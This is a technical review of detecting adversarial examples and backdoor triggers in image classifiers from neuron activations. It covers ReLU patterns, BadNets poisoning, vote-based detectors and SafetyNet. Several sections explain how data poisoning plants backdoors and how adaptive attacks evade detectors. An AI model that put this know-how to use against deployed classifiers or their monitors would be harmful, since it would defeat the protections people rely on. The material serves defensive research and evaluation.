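# Detecting adversarial and backdoor-triggered inputs from neuron activations

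## Activation patterns, adversarial examples and backdoors

Activation-based detection is a family of methods for recognising malicious inputs to a neural network by the neuron activity they cause. The network is usually an image classifier, a model that takes in pixel values and returns a label such as "stop sign". Attackers have two main ways of making it return a wrong label. They can alter an input slightly after training, which produces an adversarial example, or they can interfere with training so that the model misbehaves whenever a pattern they chose appears, which is called a backdoor. In both cases, the manipulated input has to pass through the network's neurons before it does any harm, and the detection methods are based on the claim that it activates those neurons in an unusual way.

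### What a ReLU network computes

A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias, to get a number z. A ReLU ("rectified linear unit") neuron then outputs max(0, z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. This output is the neuron's activation. The neuron is on if z is positive and off if z is negative. An input's activation pattern is the list of these states for the hidden neurons, the ones between input and output, with 1 for on and 0 for off. Conventions differ when z is exactly zero, though the choice matters little. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (Singla and Feizi, 2019) counts the neuron as on, and *CantorNet* (Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and Moser, 2024) counts it as off.

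A very small network is enough to show how this works. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and three hidden units:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 1
z₂ = x₁ − x₂
z₃ = x₂ − 0.8

If h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the three activations, the output is y = 2h₁ − 3h₂ + h₃. The network assigns class A when y is negative and class B when y is positive. Two nearby inputs give the following:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | z₁, z₂, z₃ | Activations | Pattern | Output y |
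|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.5) | 0.1, 0.1, −0.3 | 0.1, 0.1, 0 | 110 | −0.1 |
| (0.6, 0.7) | 0.3, −0.1, −0.1 | 0.3, 0, 0 | 100 | 0.6 |

Raising x₂ by 0.2 switched off the second unit and left the other two as they were, so the patterns differ in one bit.

For every input with pattern 110, the third unit contributes nothing and the first two pass on their z unchanged. The output is then 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 3(x₁ − x₂) = −x₁ + 5x₂ − 2, which is an affine function (a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant). Under pattern 100, the second term drops out, leaving 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2.

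The general formula, which Singla and Feizi prove, has the same shape. For a network with one hidden layer, weight matrices W₁ and W₂, biases b₁ and b₂, and pattern p, the output is

f(x) = W₂ diag(p) W₁ x + W₂ diag(p) b₁ + b₂

where diag(p) is a matrix with the pattern along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by it deletes the neurons that are off. The proof extends to any depth one layer at a time: with the earlier layers' pattern fixed, everything they feed forward is affine, so the next layer faces the same situation as the first.

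The set of inputs that share a pattern is a linear region. Each hidden unit contributes one inequality (z positive or z negative), so the region is a convex polyhedron. In the small network, three lines cut the plane into seven regions, although three bits allow eight patterns. No input produces the pattern 011, because that would require x₂ > 0.8, x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 all at once.

Different regions nearly always have different affine functions. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) gives this result for generic weights, provided every layer has at least one neuron on. In practice, the bit vector therefore identifies which affine function the network applied to an input.

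The Hamming distance between two patterns is the number of units that are on in one and off in the other. Here it is 1. Chaudhari and Moura (2026), in *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks*, illustrate it with the same arrangement of two inputs and three ReLUs. With a single hidden layer, the distance equals the number of neuron boundaries that a straight line between the inputs crosses. This may not hold in deeper networks, because the signal reaching a second-layer unit changes slope wherever a first-layer unit switches, so the second-layer unit can turn on and then off again along the same line. *The Space Between* (2025) shows a case where two regions are closer to each other in Hamming distance than either is to a region lying between them. A small Hamming distance is thus weak evidence that two inputs are close together, and inputs far apart can even share a pattern if they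 lie in the same large region.

The pattern also discards magnitudes, so activations of 0.001 and 50 both become 1. Some detectors therefore use the latent representation, the vector of activations at a chosen hidden layer, usually the last one before the output. This representation also does not depend on ReLU. *Unsupervised Representation Learning via Neural Activation Coding* (2021) describes two common alternatives, ELU and GELU, as smooth approximations to ReLU. A defender can still record whether an ELU or GELU neuron's output is above zero, but these bits do not generally determine a single affine function.

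### Adversarial examples

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a standard vocabulary for attacks on machine learning, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It defines an adversarial example as a modified test sample that makes a model misclassify or misbehave at deployment. Spam filters based on linear classifiers were vulnerable to such inputs by 2004. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues and, independently, Biggio and colleagues found an effective way to produce them for neural networks by following gradients, which measure how the model's output responds to small changes in each input value.

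Researchers measure the size of an adversarial change in three ways. L0 counts how many input values changed, so an attack under an L0 limit may change a few pixels completely. L2 is the Euclidean length of the change. L-infinity is the largest change to any single value, so an attack under an L-infinity limit may change every pixel, but only slightly.

Moving the first input of the small network from (0.6, 0.5) to (0.57, 0.54) changes the output from −0.1 to 0.13, which flips the class from A to B. The change has an L0 size of 2, an L2 size of 0.05 and an L-infinity size of 0.04. The activation pattern stays at 110 because the line where y equals zero runs through the inside of the linear region, so the input can cross it without switching any unit. Singla and Feizi treat this as one of two general cases, since the nearest adversarial example to an input may lie inside or outside its linear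 region. If it lies inside, a detector that reads only the bits cannot detect the change, whereas one that reads the activations themselves at least has different numbers to examine. Networks of realistic size have many more boundaries for a perturbation to cross, so some bits will probably change. Only experiments can show whether the changed bits look different from those of an ordinary input.

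Four attacks recur in the tests of detectors, and Vassilev and colleagues summarise all of them:

- The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single gradient step that worsens the model's error.
- Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) takes many such steps and after each one brings the input back within the permitted limit.
- DeepFool approximates the network as linear around the input to find a small L2 change that produces any wrong label.
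- The Carlini-Wagner attack solves an optimisation problem that trades the wrong label off against the size of the change, and comes in L0, L2 and L-infinity versions.

In their basic form, these attacks are white-box, meaning the attacker knows the model's weights. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the model's outputs, but can still succeed. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Attackers can also build an adversarial example on their own substitute model and transfer it to the target.

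### Backdoors

In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a behaviour in the model during training and later sets it off with a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. Many authors call a backdoor a "trojan".

Gu and colleagues introduced BadNets, the standard example of a backdoor attack, in 2017. The attacker stamps the trigger on some of the training images and changes their labels to a target class, and the model then trains on the mixture as usual. Because the trigger always appears with the target label, the model learns to associate the two alongside its proper task. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) reports that on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time with a square in the corner of the image as the trigger, and did not impair performance on ordinary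 digits.

The survey names the two numbers in that result. Clean data accuracy is the share of trigger-free test inputs that the model labels correctly. Attack success rate is the share of test inputs that the model assigns to the target class when the trigger is added. A successful backdoor has a high attack success rate and keeps clean data accuracy close to that of an unpoisoned model. Ordinary testing does not find backdoors because the test inputs don't contain the trigger.

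The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker altered. Suppose a set has 50,000 images in ten equal classes, and the attacker stamps 500 images from outside the target class and relabels them as the target class. The poisoning rate is 1%, but the poisoned images make up about 9% of the 5,500 images now in the target class. Detectors that examine the training data one class at a time can therefore find them much more easily than if they had to search the whole set at once.

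The basic backdoor attack has many variants. In a clean-label attack, the attacker cannot change labels, so each poisoned image still matches its label and passes human inspection. This typically takes more poisoned samples. A trigger can be class-agnostic, working on inputs of any class, or class-specific, working only on inputs from certain classes. It can be faint and spread over the whole image, or an object such as a pair of black-framed glasses. Gao and colleagues note that most attacks and defences up to 2020 dealt with class-agnostic triggers, so good results from that period may not carry over to class-specific ones.

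Adversarial examples and triggered inputs both cause a model to output a wrong label. The attacker usually computes an adversarial perturbation separately for each input, and its form depends on weaknesses the model already has. A trigger, by contrast, is arbitrary, and the same one works on many inputs. One could reasonably expect the resulting activations to differ as well, since a backdoored model was trained to respond to its trigger, while a normally trained model was not trained to respond to adversarial perturbations.

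### Screening inputs and cleaning training sets

A defender can use neuron activations to check a single input at test time, before acting on the model's answer. If the training data comes from untrusted sources, the defender can also use activations to find and remove poisoned examples before training the final model.

| | Screening an input | Cleaning a training set |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in question | Adversarial examples and triggered inputs | Poisoned data |
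| What the defender examines | One new input, without a trusted label | The whole labelled set, poisoned examples included |
| What else the defender holds | The trained model, clean data for comparison, sometimes samples of known attacks | A model trained on the suspect set, sometimes a small clean set |
| What the attacker controls | The input; for a backdoor, also the training data or the training run | Some training examples, often with their labels |

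To screen inputs, a defender normally runs clean data through the model, records the activations and sets a threshold beyond which an input counts as suspicious. A defender who has samples of known attacks can instead train a second classifier to tell attacked inputs from ordinary ones, but it may learn patterns specific to those attacks. Gao and colleagues point out that screening also adds delay to every answer, which is a problem for systems such as self-driving cars.

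Cleaning a training set is slower than screening a single input, but the delay is acceptable. The defender trains a provisional model on the suspect data, runs every example through it, and looks within each class for a group whose activations differ from the rest. The defender then removes that group and retrains the model. Unlike someone screening a single input, the defender has all the poisoned examples available to compare with one another, but does not know which examples are poisoned or how many there are.

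Defenders can inspect training data for poisoned examples only if they have the data. Gao and colleagues sort backdoor attacks into six categories by where the attacker gets in, and this kind of inspection fits only one of them, in which the victim collects poisoned data and then trains honestly. In the other five, the attacker tampers with the training software, runs the training as a hired service, distributes a ready-made model, takes part in joint training, or corrupts the weights of a model already in use. A malicious training service will not hand over its poisoned images, so its customer has to inspect the finished model or screen inputs as they arrive.

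An attacker who controls the training run also has more power over the detector, because they choose the training objective. Gao and colleagues observe that this objective can include evading a known defence. An attacker who can only contribute images has to accept the victim's training procedure. A detector may therefore work against someone who contributes images but fail against a training service, so a test result means little unless readers know which attacker the tester assumed.

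### Detection rates, false positives and adaptive attacks

Most detectors give each input a score and flag those above a threshold. The detection rate is the share of attacked inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs that it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but cannot reduce either. A detection rate is close to useless without its false positive rate, because a detector that flags every input has a detection rate of 100%.

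Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, curve. The area under it, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is what guessing achieves. If two attacked inputs score 0.9 and 0.6 and three ordinary ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the attacked input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

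The AUROC does not account for how rare attacks are, and in use they may be very rare. If 100 of a million inputs are attacked, a detector with a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% catches 95 attacks but also raises 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. For a screening system, the most informative figure is often the detection rate at a very low false positive rate, which can be poor even when the AUROC is good. False positives do less damage when a detector is used to clean a training set, because they usually only remove some good examples.

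All these figures depend on which attacks the tester tried. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the detector it must evade. The attacker looks for an input that fools the model and that the detector scores as normal. For a backdoor, the attacker looks for a trigger and poisoned data that produce activations similar to those of clean data. White-box access to the model alone does not make an attack adaptive, since an attacker may know every weight and still be unaware of the detector.

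Detectors have a poor record against attacks designed to evade them. Vassilev and colleagues recount that Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and that Tramèr and colleagues later circumvented 13 published defences with attacks tailored to each. A high detection rate against FGSM, DeepFool or the original BadNets shows that those attacks leave a trace when the attacker isn't trying to hide it. The trace's usefulness for defence depends on how hard it is for an attacker to remove.

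## Voting on which ReLUs switch on in ResNet-50

The simplest activation-based detector uses only which neurons are on, not how strongly they fire. Jamil, King and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Dual Graphs of Polyhedral Decompositions for the Detection of Adversarial Attacks* on ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Without changing the trained network, they recorded each image's activation pattern, with one bit for whether each ReLU was on, and used a vote among selected bits to classify the image as clean or adversarial.

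ResNet-50 has 17 ReLU layers. The first four have 802,816 units each, the next four have half as many, the next six a quarter and the last three an eighth. At one bit per unit, each image produces about 6.3 million bits. The clean images were the 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set, and each had two attacked versions. The first was made using FGSM with a step of 0.01, which moves every input value up or down by that amount. The second came from DAmageNet, an existing set of 50,000 adversarial images designed to fool many networks by drawing their attention away from the important part of the image. DAmageNet's changes are easier to see than FGSM's.

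### Choosing the bits

For each unit, Jamil and colleagues compared two firing rates: P, the share of clean images that switch the unit on, and P̂, the same share for attacked images. A unit that was on for every image of one kind and off for every image of the other would have a difference of 1 between its rates. The largest difference in ResNet-50 was about 0.6 for FGSM and 0.4 for DAmageNet. Classifying an equal mix of clean and attacked images using a unit with a difference of 0.6 would be 80% accurate. Many units gave no information. In the third layer, for example, more than 15% of the units were on for every clean image and every FGSM image.

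The researchers then used a threshold λ to define four sets of units:

- C₁: on for at least a share λ of clean images
- C₂: off for at least a share λ of attacked images
- C₃: off for at least a share λ of clean images
- C₄: on for at least a share λ of attacked images

The method allows a different threshold for each set, but the paper uses one value for all four. Units in both C₁ and C₂ form group A, where being on counts as a vote for clean. Units in both C₃ and C₄ form group B, where being off counts as a vote for clean. The detector accepts the image if at least half of the selected units vote for clean, and flags it otherwise.

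A unit gets a vote only if it passes the threshold λ on both clean and attacked images. With λ at 0.77, a unit with P = 0.80 and P̂ = 0.22 enters group A, because it is on for 80% of clean images and off for 78% of attacked ones. A unit with P = 0.95 and P̂ = 0.40 does not, because it is off for only 60% of attacked images. At this threshold, only five units qualified for FGSM. Two were in the ninth ReLU layer and were usually on for clean images, and three were in the tenth and were usually off for clean images. No units qualified at 0.78.

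### The results

The researchers chose the bits using 40,000 clean and 40,000 attacked images, compared thresholds on another 5,000 of each, and kept the last 5,000 of each for a final test. Accuracy is the share of images classified correctly when half are clean and half are attacked.

| Attack | Threshold λ | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.77 (5 bits) | 83% | not reported |
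| FGSM | 0.54 | 90.98% | 89.84% |
| FGSM | 0.51 | 91.14% | not reported |
| DAmageNet | 0.61 | 90.38% | 90.81% |

For FGSM, accuracy peaked at a threshold of 0.51, but Jamil and colleagues chose 0.54 for the test because it needed far fewer bits and was almost as accurate. DAmageNet's firing rates differed less, so it required a lower range of thresholds. It also required about a tenth as many bits.

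These results show that on/off bits alone carry a good deal of information about both attacks. Detection using only five of the 6.3 million bits does much better than guessing.

### Why many weak votes can beat a few strong ones

A unit that passes the threshold λ votes correctly on at least a share λ of each kind of image, so its firing rates for the two kinds differ by at least 2λ − 1. This minimum difference is 0.54 at λ = 0.77 but only 0.02 at λ = 0.51, so the larger set of voting units at 0.51 includes some that are barely better than chance. Below 0.5, a unit can qualify even if it fires equally often for both kinds of image. This probably explains why accuracy first rose as the threshold increased from 0.45, while the number of voting bits fell sharply.

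Weak votes are useful because their errors can cancel. If every bit votes correctly 51% of the time and the bits err independently, a majority of 101 bits is right about 58% of the time, a majority of 1,001 about 74%, and a majority of 10,001 about 98%. The expected share of correct votes stays at 51% as bits are added, but the random variation around it shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of votes.

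Correlation between the errors weakens this effect. If N bits are each correct with probability p, and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the share of correct votes is

p(1 − p) × [1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ]

The first term in the brackets vanishes as N grows, but the second approaches ρ, so any number of bits is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent bits. With a correlation of just 0.01, the 10,001 bits in the example are equivalent to about 99 independent bits, and the majority's accuracy falls from 98% to roughly 58%.

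The five-bit result suggests that the bits' errors in ResNet-50 are far from independent. Each bit was right on at least 77% of the clean training images and at least 77% of the attacked ones. If five bits that accurate erred independently, their majority vote would be right about 92% of the time, but the measured accuracy was 83%. Independent errors could explain the 83% only if the bits' individual accuracy had fallen below 70% on the validation images, which is unlikely because the bits were selected on 40,000 images of each kind.

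Errors are likely to be correlated because a convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position, so neighbouring units respond to overlapping patches of the image with identical weights. *Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) measured correlations in a spiking ResNet, a related type of network whose neurons either fire or stay silent at each time step. Most were weak, but between 7% and 14% of neuron pairs in the consecutive layers examined had a statistically significant positive correlation. These correlations make independence a poor assumption, although they describe firing across all the test images and don't directly measure how often two detector bits make the same mistake.

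More votes did not always help. For DAmageNet, accuracy dropped significantly when the threshold went below 0.61. Every bit gets one vote regardless of its quality, so a large group of weak bits with shared errors can outvote better ones. Jamil and colleagues list better ways of combining the votes among their open questions.

### What 91% accuracy means when attacks are rare

At a threshold of 0.51, the detector accepted 86.0% of clean validation images (a 14% false positive rate) and flagged 96.2% of FGSM images. Its accuracy of about 91% is the average of 86.0% and 96.2%.

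If one image in 1,000 is attacked, rather than one in two, the detector flags an average of about 140 of the 999 clean images (999 × 0.14) and 0.962 attacked ones per 1,000 images. That is about 145 false alarms for each true one. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall from 14% to just under 0.1% at the same detection rate, or attacks would have to make up about one image in eight at the current error rates.

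A defender could require a larger share of "attacked" votes before raising an alarm, but Jamil and colleagues report results only for the 50% rule, so it isn't clear how many attacks a stricter rule would miss. Under the 50% rule, the vote is too inaccurate to block images automatically in a system that is rarely attacked. It might still be useful as a first filter that takes little computation, if a second, more precise check examined everything it flagged.

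### From votes to a trained classifier

A year later, the same group published *Hamming Similarity and Graph Laplacians for Class Partitioning and Adversarial Image Detection* (Jamil, Liu and colleagues, 2023). They first tested whether bits could separate ordinary classes. They defined the similarity of two images as the share of selected bits that match, and used a standard graph method to split a collection of images into two groups with high similarity within each. With 1,000 bits per layer, this separated tench (a fish) from thunder snakes with 60% accuracy in the first ReLU layer and 99% in the last, so the bits in late layers depend heavily on what the picture shows.

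For attack detection, they replaced the equal vote with a linear support vector machine, which learns a weight for each bit. SafetyNet, an older detector, also gives discrete ReLU codes to a support vector machine. The researchers used only the last ReLU layer, and selected 1,000 or 2,048 of its 100,352 bits. For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier on the latent representation, which has 2,048 values. On 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, the accuracies were as follows:

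| Attack | 1,000 bits | 2,048 bits | Latent representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAmageNet | 97.8% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| FGSM | 93.5% | 98.1% | 96.25% |
| PGD | 91.7% | 97.0% | 90.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 95.8% | 99.2% | 96.2% |
| All four together | 95.9% | 97.9% | 94.2% |

These numbers look much better than the vote's and cover stronger attacks, but a flaw in the procedure makes them hard to interpret. Jamil and colleagues selected the bits separately for clean and attacked images, then combined the data. The seventh column, for example, might hold one neuron's bit for clean images and a different neuron's bit for attacked ones. The classifier could then learn to recognise which neurons the researchers had picked, as well as any trace of the attack. A deployed detector could not use this procedure, because choosing which bits to read requires already knowing whether the image was attacked.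 The comparison with the latent representation may also favour the bits, because the latent representation needed no selection. The effect would be small if the two lists of neurons overlapped almost completely, but the researchers do not report the overlap.

*The Sign Code* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that on/off bits matter in ordinary classification. The researchers gave each test image the majority label of the training images whose last-layer bits were closest in Hamming distance. Across 540 models of three architectures, including some with GELU and other smooth activations, this matched the full network's accuracy when the network was large enough. Flipping the signs of a random 20% of neuron outputs reduced accuracy to roughly chance. In contrast, a ResNet-18 still classified 93–95% of images correctly when every magnitude was replaced with a random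 number and the signs were kept. The same replacement lowered the accuracy of plain feedforward networks by 32 to 36 percentage points with three of the four activation functions, so magnitudes sometimes matter too.

Their explanation also relies on many weak votes. Each neuron's sign slightly favours one class over another, and the sum of these votes grows in proportion to the layer's width, while the noise from the magnitudes grows at most with the square root of the width. The experiments used small image datasets and did not test attack detection, but they make it likely that an attack which changes the label also changes many late-layer bits. However, the attack may change them to the normal bits of the wrong class, and a detector would then find nothing abnormal in that layer.

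### Attacked images or unusual images

Jamil and colleagues ask in their 2022 paper whether the method detects adversarial images specifically or any image that differs from the training data. Their results give some reason to suspect the latter. They calculated the firing rates over all 1,000 classes together, so the vote cannot show whether a pattern fits the label that the network chose. It can only detect what attacked images of many classes have in common. For FGSM, the second layer had the most voting bits. Units this close to the input mostly respond to edges and fine texture, so many of the votes may be reactions to the grainy noise that FGSM adds. Jamil and colleagues also do not say how many of the FGSM images fooled ResNet-50, so the 96.2% is a share of all altered images, whether or not the attack succeeded.

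Other disturbances also affect binary activity. In the spiking network of *Rare Events, Real Signals*, random noise and FGSM both disrupted the usual relationship between neurons in successive layers, mainly in the early and middle layers. *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Khaitan and Banerjee, 2026) examined unattacked images, using bits that record whether a weight multiplied by its incoming activation is large, rather than whether a unit is on. In ResNet-50, the average distance between the classes' bit statistics was 0.227 for ordinary ImageNet photographs and 0.078 for ImageNet-R, which contains stylised versions of the same kinds of object. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) starts from the activation pattern to detect unfamiliar inputs in general. The vote could be tested directly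 by running it on blurred, noisy or stylised images and counting the false alarms.

Detectors tuned to one type of attack can avoid part of this problem by looking for a more specific trace. *SpaNN* (2025) targets adversarial patches, which heavily alter one area of an image. It sums a layer's channels into a two-dimensional map, converts the map to binary at many thresholds, and examines how the active positions cluster at each one. This keeps the location of the activity and some of its strength, both of which a simple vote count discards.

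In the 2022 and 2023 experiments, the researchers used examples of each attack they tested to choose the bits or train the classifier. They did not test whether bits chosen for FGSM also detect DAmageNet, nor did they run an adaptive attack. Under the voting rule, an attacker who knew the detector would need only half of the selected bits to match those of a clean image, not the whole activation pattern. If the bits' errors are correlated, one change to the image could make many of them match at once.

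## SafetyNet and its discrete ReLU codes

Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017), by contrast, planned for adaptive attacks from the start when they designed the older detector *SafetyNet*. They hypothesized that adversarial examples work by producing activation patterns in a network's late ReLU layers that natural images do not produce. The output layer learned from natural patterns, so its outputs for unfamiliar ones are unreliable.

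If this is right, a detector that has learned the natural patterns should recognise adversarial examples, including those from attacks it was not trained on. The hypothesis would also explain why adversarial examples often transfer between networks, because an image that causes an unfamiliar pattern in one network would tend to cause one in another. Lu and colleagues also claimed that an attacker would find it very hard to produce an image that both fools the classifier and causes a pattern the detector accepts.

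### Turning activations into codes

SafetyNet leaves the classifier unchanged and attaches a detector to one of its late layers. The detector first quantises the layer, replacing each activation with one of a few discrete levels. One threshold gives two levels and a binary code, while three give four levels and what Lu and colleagues call a quaternary code. A binary code with its threshold at zero is the same as the layer's activation pattern.

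A support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel (RBF-SVM) then compares the code c with codes stored from training:

f(c) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−‖c − cᵢ‖² / 2σ²) + b

Here cᵢ is a stored code, yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on whether that code came from a natural or an adversarial image, αᵢ is a learned weight and b is a learned constant. The detector accepts or rejects the image based on the sign of f(c). Each stored code shifts the score towards its own class. The exponential makes this shift smaller for stored codes farther from c, and the width σ controls how quickly it shrinks with distance.

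For binary codes, each differing bit adds exactly 1 to the squared distance, so the squared distance equals the Hamming distance. With σ = 1, a stored code d bits away contributes exp(−d/2), multiplied by its weight:

| Bits that differ | Contribution | Change if one more bit matches |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.0067 | 0.0044 |
| 20 | 0.000045 | 0.000029 |

At a distance of 20 bits, the contribution is exp(−10), and correcting one bit changes the score about 8,000 times less than it does at 2 bits. Far from every stored code, f(c) is almost equal to b and small changes to the image barely change it, so an attacker adjusting an image step by step gets almost no indication of which direction leads towards an acceptable code.

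Quantisation removes even this faint signal. To compute how the detector's score responds to a pixel, an attacker multiplies three rates of change: the score's response to the code, the code's response to the activations, and the activations' response to the pixel. The code stays constant until an activation crosses a threshold, then jumps, so the second rate, and therefore the product, is zero almost everywhere.

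The kernel cannot be too narrow, because with σ = 1 a new natural image would also need to match a stored code almost perfectly to get a kernel value well above zero. The last hidden layer of VGG19, one of the networks that Lu and colleagues used, has 4,096 units, and 20 bits is less than half a percent of them. A usable detector therefore needs a wider kernel, but this gives the attacker larger changes in the score to use as a guide. At σ = 5, correcting one bit at a distance of 20 changes the score by 0.014, about 460 times as much as at σ = 1.

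### Rejecting uncertain answers

SafetyNet also rejects images the classifier is unsure about. It divides the second-highest class probability by the highest and rejects the image if the ratio is above a limit. For example, an image with a 60% probability of being a dog and 15% of being a cat has a ratio of 0.25. Lu and colleagues set the limit at 0.25 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and at 0.5 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

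They added this rule because they had noticed a trade-off. Adversarial examples that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence tended to have more abnormal activation patterns, so the SVM caught them more easily. DeepFool changes an image just enough to alter its label. Its images often had activation patterns that looked normal, but the classifier was also unsure about them. Each check therefore tends to catch what the other misses, at least for the attacks in these experiments.

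On its own, the rule rejected 7.2% of unattacked CIFAR-10 images and 11.0% of unattacked ImageNet images. The SVM's false alarms add to these rates.

### Attacks that ignore the detector

Lu and colleagues attached the detector to a late layer of a 32-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 and to the last hidden layer of VGG19 for ImageNet. They attacked both classifiers with FGSM, two iterative versions of it (one limited in L2 and one in L-infinity) and DeepFool. They compared SafetyNet with a detector subnetwork from Metzen and colleagues, a small neural network that takes the classifier's unquantised activations as input.

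When training and testing used the same attack, the two detectors did about equally well, so quantisation discarded little information useful for detection. DeepFool was the hardest attack to detect, and it was harder to detect on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Lu and colleagues suggest that having more classes makes it easier to exploit a local classifier error "without producing strange ReLU activations". When they required DeepFool to push the image out of its five most likely classes, the attack became much weaker.

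Lu and colleagues then trained each detector on the L-infinity attack alone and tested it on the others. SafetyNet lost less accuracy than the subnetwork on CIFAR-10, and relatively little on ImageNet. They attribute this to the coarseness of the codes, which hides subtle features specific to one attack. This is a better test than the bit vote received, because the attacks were new to the detector. However, all four attacks follow the gradient of the same classifier, so the experiment does not show how SafetyNet would respond to a very different kind of attack.

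### Attacks on the classifier and detector together

Lu and colleagues then ran adaptive versions of their attacks, which targeted the classifier and the detector jointly, against both detectors, using four-level codes for SafetyNet. The figures are the percentages of attacked images that the classifier mislabelled and the detector missed, so lower is better for the defender.

| Data and joint attack | SafetyNet's SVM | SVM and confidence rule | Subnetwork | Subnetwork and confidence rule |
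|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L0 | 19.73 | 9.86 | 20.73 | 19.69 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 18.70 | 7.32 | 12.30 | 11.57 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 6.86 | 3.41 | 1.89 | 1.19 |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 22.01 | 8.32 | 96.24 | 35.39 |
| ImageNet, L0 | 25.15 | 23.19 | 70.52 | 52.56 |
| ImageNet, L2 | 26.40 | 15.05 | 36.43 | 26.66 |
| ImageNet, FGSM | 12.97 | 8.26 | 21.25 | 12.16 |
| ImageNet, DeepFool | 45.26 | 2.32 | 100.00 | 4.49 |
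| ImageNet, DeepFool outside top five | 30.08 | 15.52 | 42.24 | 21.99 |

SafetyNet's largest advantage over the subnetwork was against DeepFool. On CIFAR-10, without the confidence rule, 22.01% of the attacked images got past SafetyNet and 96.24% got past the subnetwork. Adding the rule reduced SafetyNet's figure to 8.32%. On ImageNet, also without the rule, 45.26% got past SafetyNet and 100% got past the subnetwork. The subnetwork did better against the L2 and FGSM attacks on CIFAR-10 when neither detector had the rule, and it still did better against FGSM when both had it.

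On ImageNet, most of the protection against DeepFool came from the confidence rule. Adding the rule to the subnetwork cut its failure rate from 100% to 4.49%, close to SafetyNet's 2.32%. A defender could apply this rule without using hidden activations. It works against DeepFool because the attack stops as soon as the label changes, which leaves the classifier with low confidence in the new label. An attacker who continued until confidence was high would pass the rule, and the attack would then succeed only if the SVM missed the image.

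The percentages also include attempts that never fooled the classifier. In the L2 attack on SafetyNet for CIFAR-10, only 29.6% of the images ended up with a wrong label. The SVM missed 18.70% of all the images, which is 63% of those that fooled the classifier. The equivalent share for the subnetwork was 31%. In the remaining 70% of attempts on SafetyNet, either the need to evade the detector kept the attack from changing the label or the attack was too weak. A stronger attack could have raised the failure rate considerably, because the classifier had no protection of its own.

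There is also reason to doubt that the DeepFool attack adapted to the detectors. The classifier's mean confidence in its top label for these images was 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and 43.93% on ImageNet when the attack targeted SafetyNet, and 73.72% and 43.93% when it targeted the subnetwork. The L2 attack's images differed much more between the two detectors, with mean confidences of 69.36% and 96.68% on CIFAR-10. The nearly identical DeepFool figures suggest that the choice of detector hardly affected the images. If so, the most impressive comparison in the table may not be good evidence of how the detectors perform against an attacker who is trying to avoid detection.

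### Matching photographs to depth maps

Lu and colleagues also built SceneProof, an application meant to prove that a photograph shows a real scene. The camera records a depth map along with the picture, and a VGG19 classifier checks whether the two match. The training set had 283,560 pairs, half natural and half with a swapped, predicted or otherwise manipulated depth map. An attacker could alter only the depth map.

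In the white-box joint attack, the attacker had access to the internals of SafetyNet. Because the real detector offers no usable gradient, Lu and colleagues gave this attacker a smoothed version of it to search with. They note that smoothing makes the search possible but can approximate the real detector badly. They also ran transfer attacks from other networks. For each attack, they tested 3,200 pairs and counted errors that the detector missed:

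| Attack | Real scenes called fake, no detector | Real scenes called fake, SafetyNet | Fakes called real, no detector | Fakes called real, SafetyNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 0% | 16.3% | 9.7% |
| White-box joint attack | 55.3% | 3.7% | 32.8% | 16.3% |
| Transfer from a fine-tuned ResNet | 40.3% | 27.2% | 15.6% | 1.3% |
| Transfer from a fine-tuned VGG19 | 3.1% | 0% | 20% | 17.2% |

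Lu and colleagues concluded that attacks on SafetyNet tend to fail even when the attacker has full access. The white-box attack raised the error for fakes, the outcome that concerned them most, from 9.7% to only 16.3%.

The results for real scenes suggest the opposite. Without a detector, the white-box attack did better than the transfer from ResNet, as expected when an attacker has more information. With SafetyNet in place, the transfer attack succeeded on 27.2% of real scenes and the white-box attack on only 3.7%. Depth maps that fooled the complete system therefore existed, but the white-box search failed to find them. A defender can't use that attack's low success rate to estimate how many such inputs there are.

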